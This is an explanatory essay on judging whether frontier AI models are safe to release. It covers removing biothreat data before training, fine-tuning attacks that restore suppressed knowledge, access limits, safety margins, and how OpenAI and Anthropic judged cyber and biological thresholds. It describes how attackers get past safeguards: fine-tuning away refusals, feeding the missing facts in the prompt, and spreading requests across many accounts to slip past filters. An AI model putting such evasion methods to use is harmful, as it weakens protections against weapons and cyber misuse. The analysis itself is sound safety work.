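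The Frontier Model Forum accepts a relative argument if the new model is less capable than one that was safe without safeguards. It also accepts one if the new model is about as capable as a model that safeguards have made safe, and will have similar safeguards. Developers of open-weight models can rarely use the second option, because people who download the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without filters.

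### Removing the knowledge before training

An attacker cannot recover an ability that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

A filter checked every document against a list of terms. In one version, documents with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove them. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

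They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that Che and colleagues also used. A model could score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer without showing the model the other options. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

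They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier methods of suppressing knowledge after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and Che and colleagues undid most of those they tested in far fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

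This is better evidence of inability than a failed prompt, but it covers only attackers with a small budget. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which comes to about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. The attacker in the gpt-oss study had at least 10,000 times that budget. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands. They think good training data may be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker who obtains an existing dataset avoids that cost.

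Filtering failed to protect the models when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions about biology papers, and gave the models each question with the abstract that contained its answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. Models that also had circuit breaking resisted this attack, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstract.

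O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the passage, the user could have found it without the model, so the model would provide little uplift. This is convincing when the user needs a single fact from a single page, but less so when the user needs someone to combine dozens of technical papers and explain what went wrong in an experiment.

Filtering also has to be thorough. In training gpt-oss, OpenAI used about half the usual amount of text from several biology datasets and filtered out some hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak by the standards of the time, and a stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology in its training data.

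The method also does not suit every danger. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. It may also work poorly against hacking. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking skill grew out of general abilities such as programming, and a developer that sells its model to programmers could hardly remove programming from the training data.

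### Restricting people to an approved task

A developer can leave an ability in a model but limit who can use it. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The model also powers Claude Security, which is open to all Claude Enterprise customers. What those customers can do depends on both the model and how Anthropic built the product.

OpenAI restricted its model Astra in a similar way. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards can slow, pause or stop a task that looks like cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users may have to review the flagged action, while a task run through the API stops.

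A filter and an access rule can support each other. Suppose each harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. Someone who can make 200 requests has an 87% chance of at least one success. If the developer closes an account after three catches, the chance falls to about 3% per account, because the account closes if the first three requests are all caught. But a person who can open 100 accounts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The bound therefore depends on identity checks at least as much as on the filter.

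Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their chances would improve with repeated attempts. A bound of this kind also stops holding if a vetted customer's login leaks, someone steals the weights, or the developer relaxes the rules, which developers have a commercial reason to do. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly flag legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and customers will not put up with many such interruptions. If the developer responds by making the filter less sensitive, users can reach more of the model's abilities even though the model itself hasn't changed.

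### A safety margin in numbers

A safety margin is the gap between a model's measured score and the score the developer judges dangerous. Redwood Research points out that elicitation can be imprecise as long as this margin is wide enough to cover the capability the test missed.

Suppose a developer takes the expert baseline on ProtocolQA, 54%, as its danger threshold. It fine-tunes its model, tests it on 200 similar questions and gets a score of 38%, which leaves a margin of 16 points. The developer then adds up what could raise the score:

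| Allowance | Points added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | – | 38.0% |
| Sampling error, at 95% confidence | 5.6 | 43.6% |
| Better elicitation available today | 4.0 | 47.6% |
| New methods in the first year | 5.0 | 52.6% |
| New methods in the second year | 5.0 | 57.6% |

The four points for better elicitation are the largest gain in hacking from any of Wallace and colleagues' additional methods. The five points a year are an assumption. On these figures, the margin lasts about 15 months, after which the developer would have to retest the model or add safeguards. If it had published the weights, it could retest the model but not add safeguards.

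The weakest number in the table is the allowance for new methods. In AISI's example from its cyber tasks, a larger token budget alone raised a model's score from 5% to 30%. A 25-point gain would immediately use up this developer's whole margin.

A developer could base the allowance on experience. For example, it could rerun 19 of its earlier models and record how far the best known score of each had risen in the year after release. If the next model is like the others, the chance that its gain will be larger than all 19 is one in 20, so the largest past gain would be a margin with 95% confidence. However, AISI found that recent models make much better use of extra computation than older ones, so gains may be growing, in which case the true chance of exceeding the margin would be higher than 5%.

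The danger threshold of 54% is also uncertain. It is the 80th-percentile score among the experts OpenAI tested. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers who use expert performance as a threshold assume that the risk becomes unacceptable only near that level. If a model that scores 45% could already help a novice enough to make the risk unacceptable, the margin would be seven points instead of 16, and the allowances for sampling error and for today's elicitation methods would exceed it.

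### "Cannot rule out" and "falls short"

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide whether a new model had crossed a threshold for severe harm. OpenAI had to decide whether Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a Critical model as one that, if suitably equipped, could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction.

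OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" this level of capability. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations that showed significant advances in hacking and agentic programming. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

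OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still said there was only preliminary evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to meet it. Astra's later results on AISI's hardest cyber range are consistent with that conclusion. Because of its early announcement, OpenAI had treated the model as possibly Critical for more than three weeks before it was sure.

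A year earlier, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. That may have been correct for those models, but the tests did not cover what an attacker could do by combining gpt-oss with the much stronger models of 2026.

Anthropic's case concerned chemical and biological weapons, for which the company has two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Trials such as Hong and colleagues' are mainly relevant to CB-1 because they measure how far novices get with known methods. They provide little evidence about whether a model could replace those experts.

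In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. It classified Claude Opus 5 the same way and later did so for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the general-access counterpart of Mythos 5.1, with biological safeguards, so the release did not depend only on the model's lack of capability. If the CB-2 judgement is wrong, those safeguards would have to stop organised groups with far more time and skill than novices.

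The two companies phrased their conclusions differently, and the difference can decide whether a model is treated as dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. It will treat the model as dangerous if its rule is to act unless it can rule the capability out, but it will conclude that the model falls short if it asks which answer is more likely. Anthropic has used the stricter rule before. O'Brien and colleagues note that it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use such weapons. A stated probability would make such decisions easier to compare than "some uncertainty" does.

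The wording of the threshold can matter as much as the evidence. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's policy used to describe CB-2 as helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 requires that the model be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model can help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace its best member. Mythos 5 might therefore have been harder to place below CB-2 under the earlier wording.
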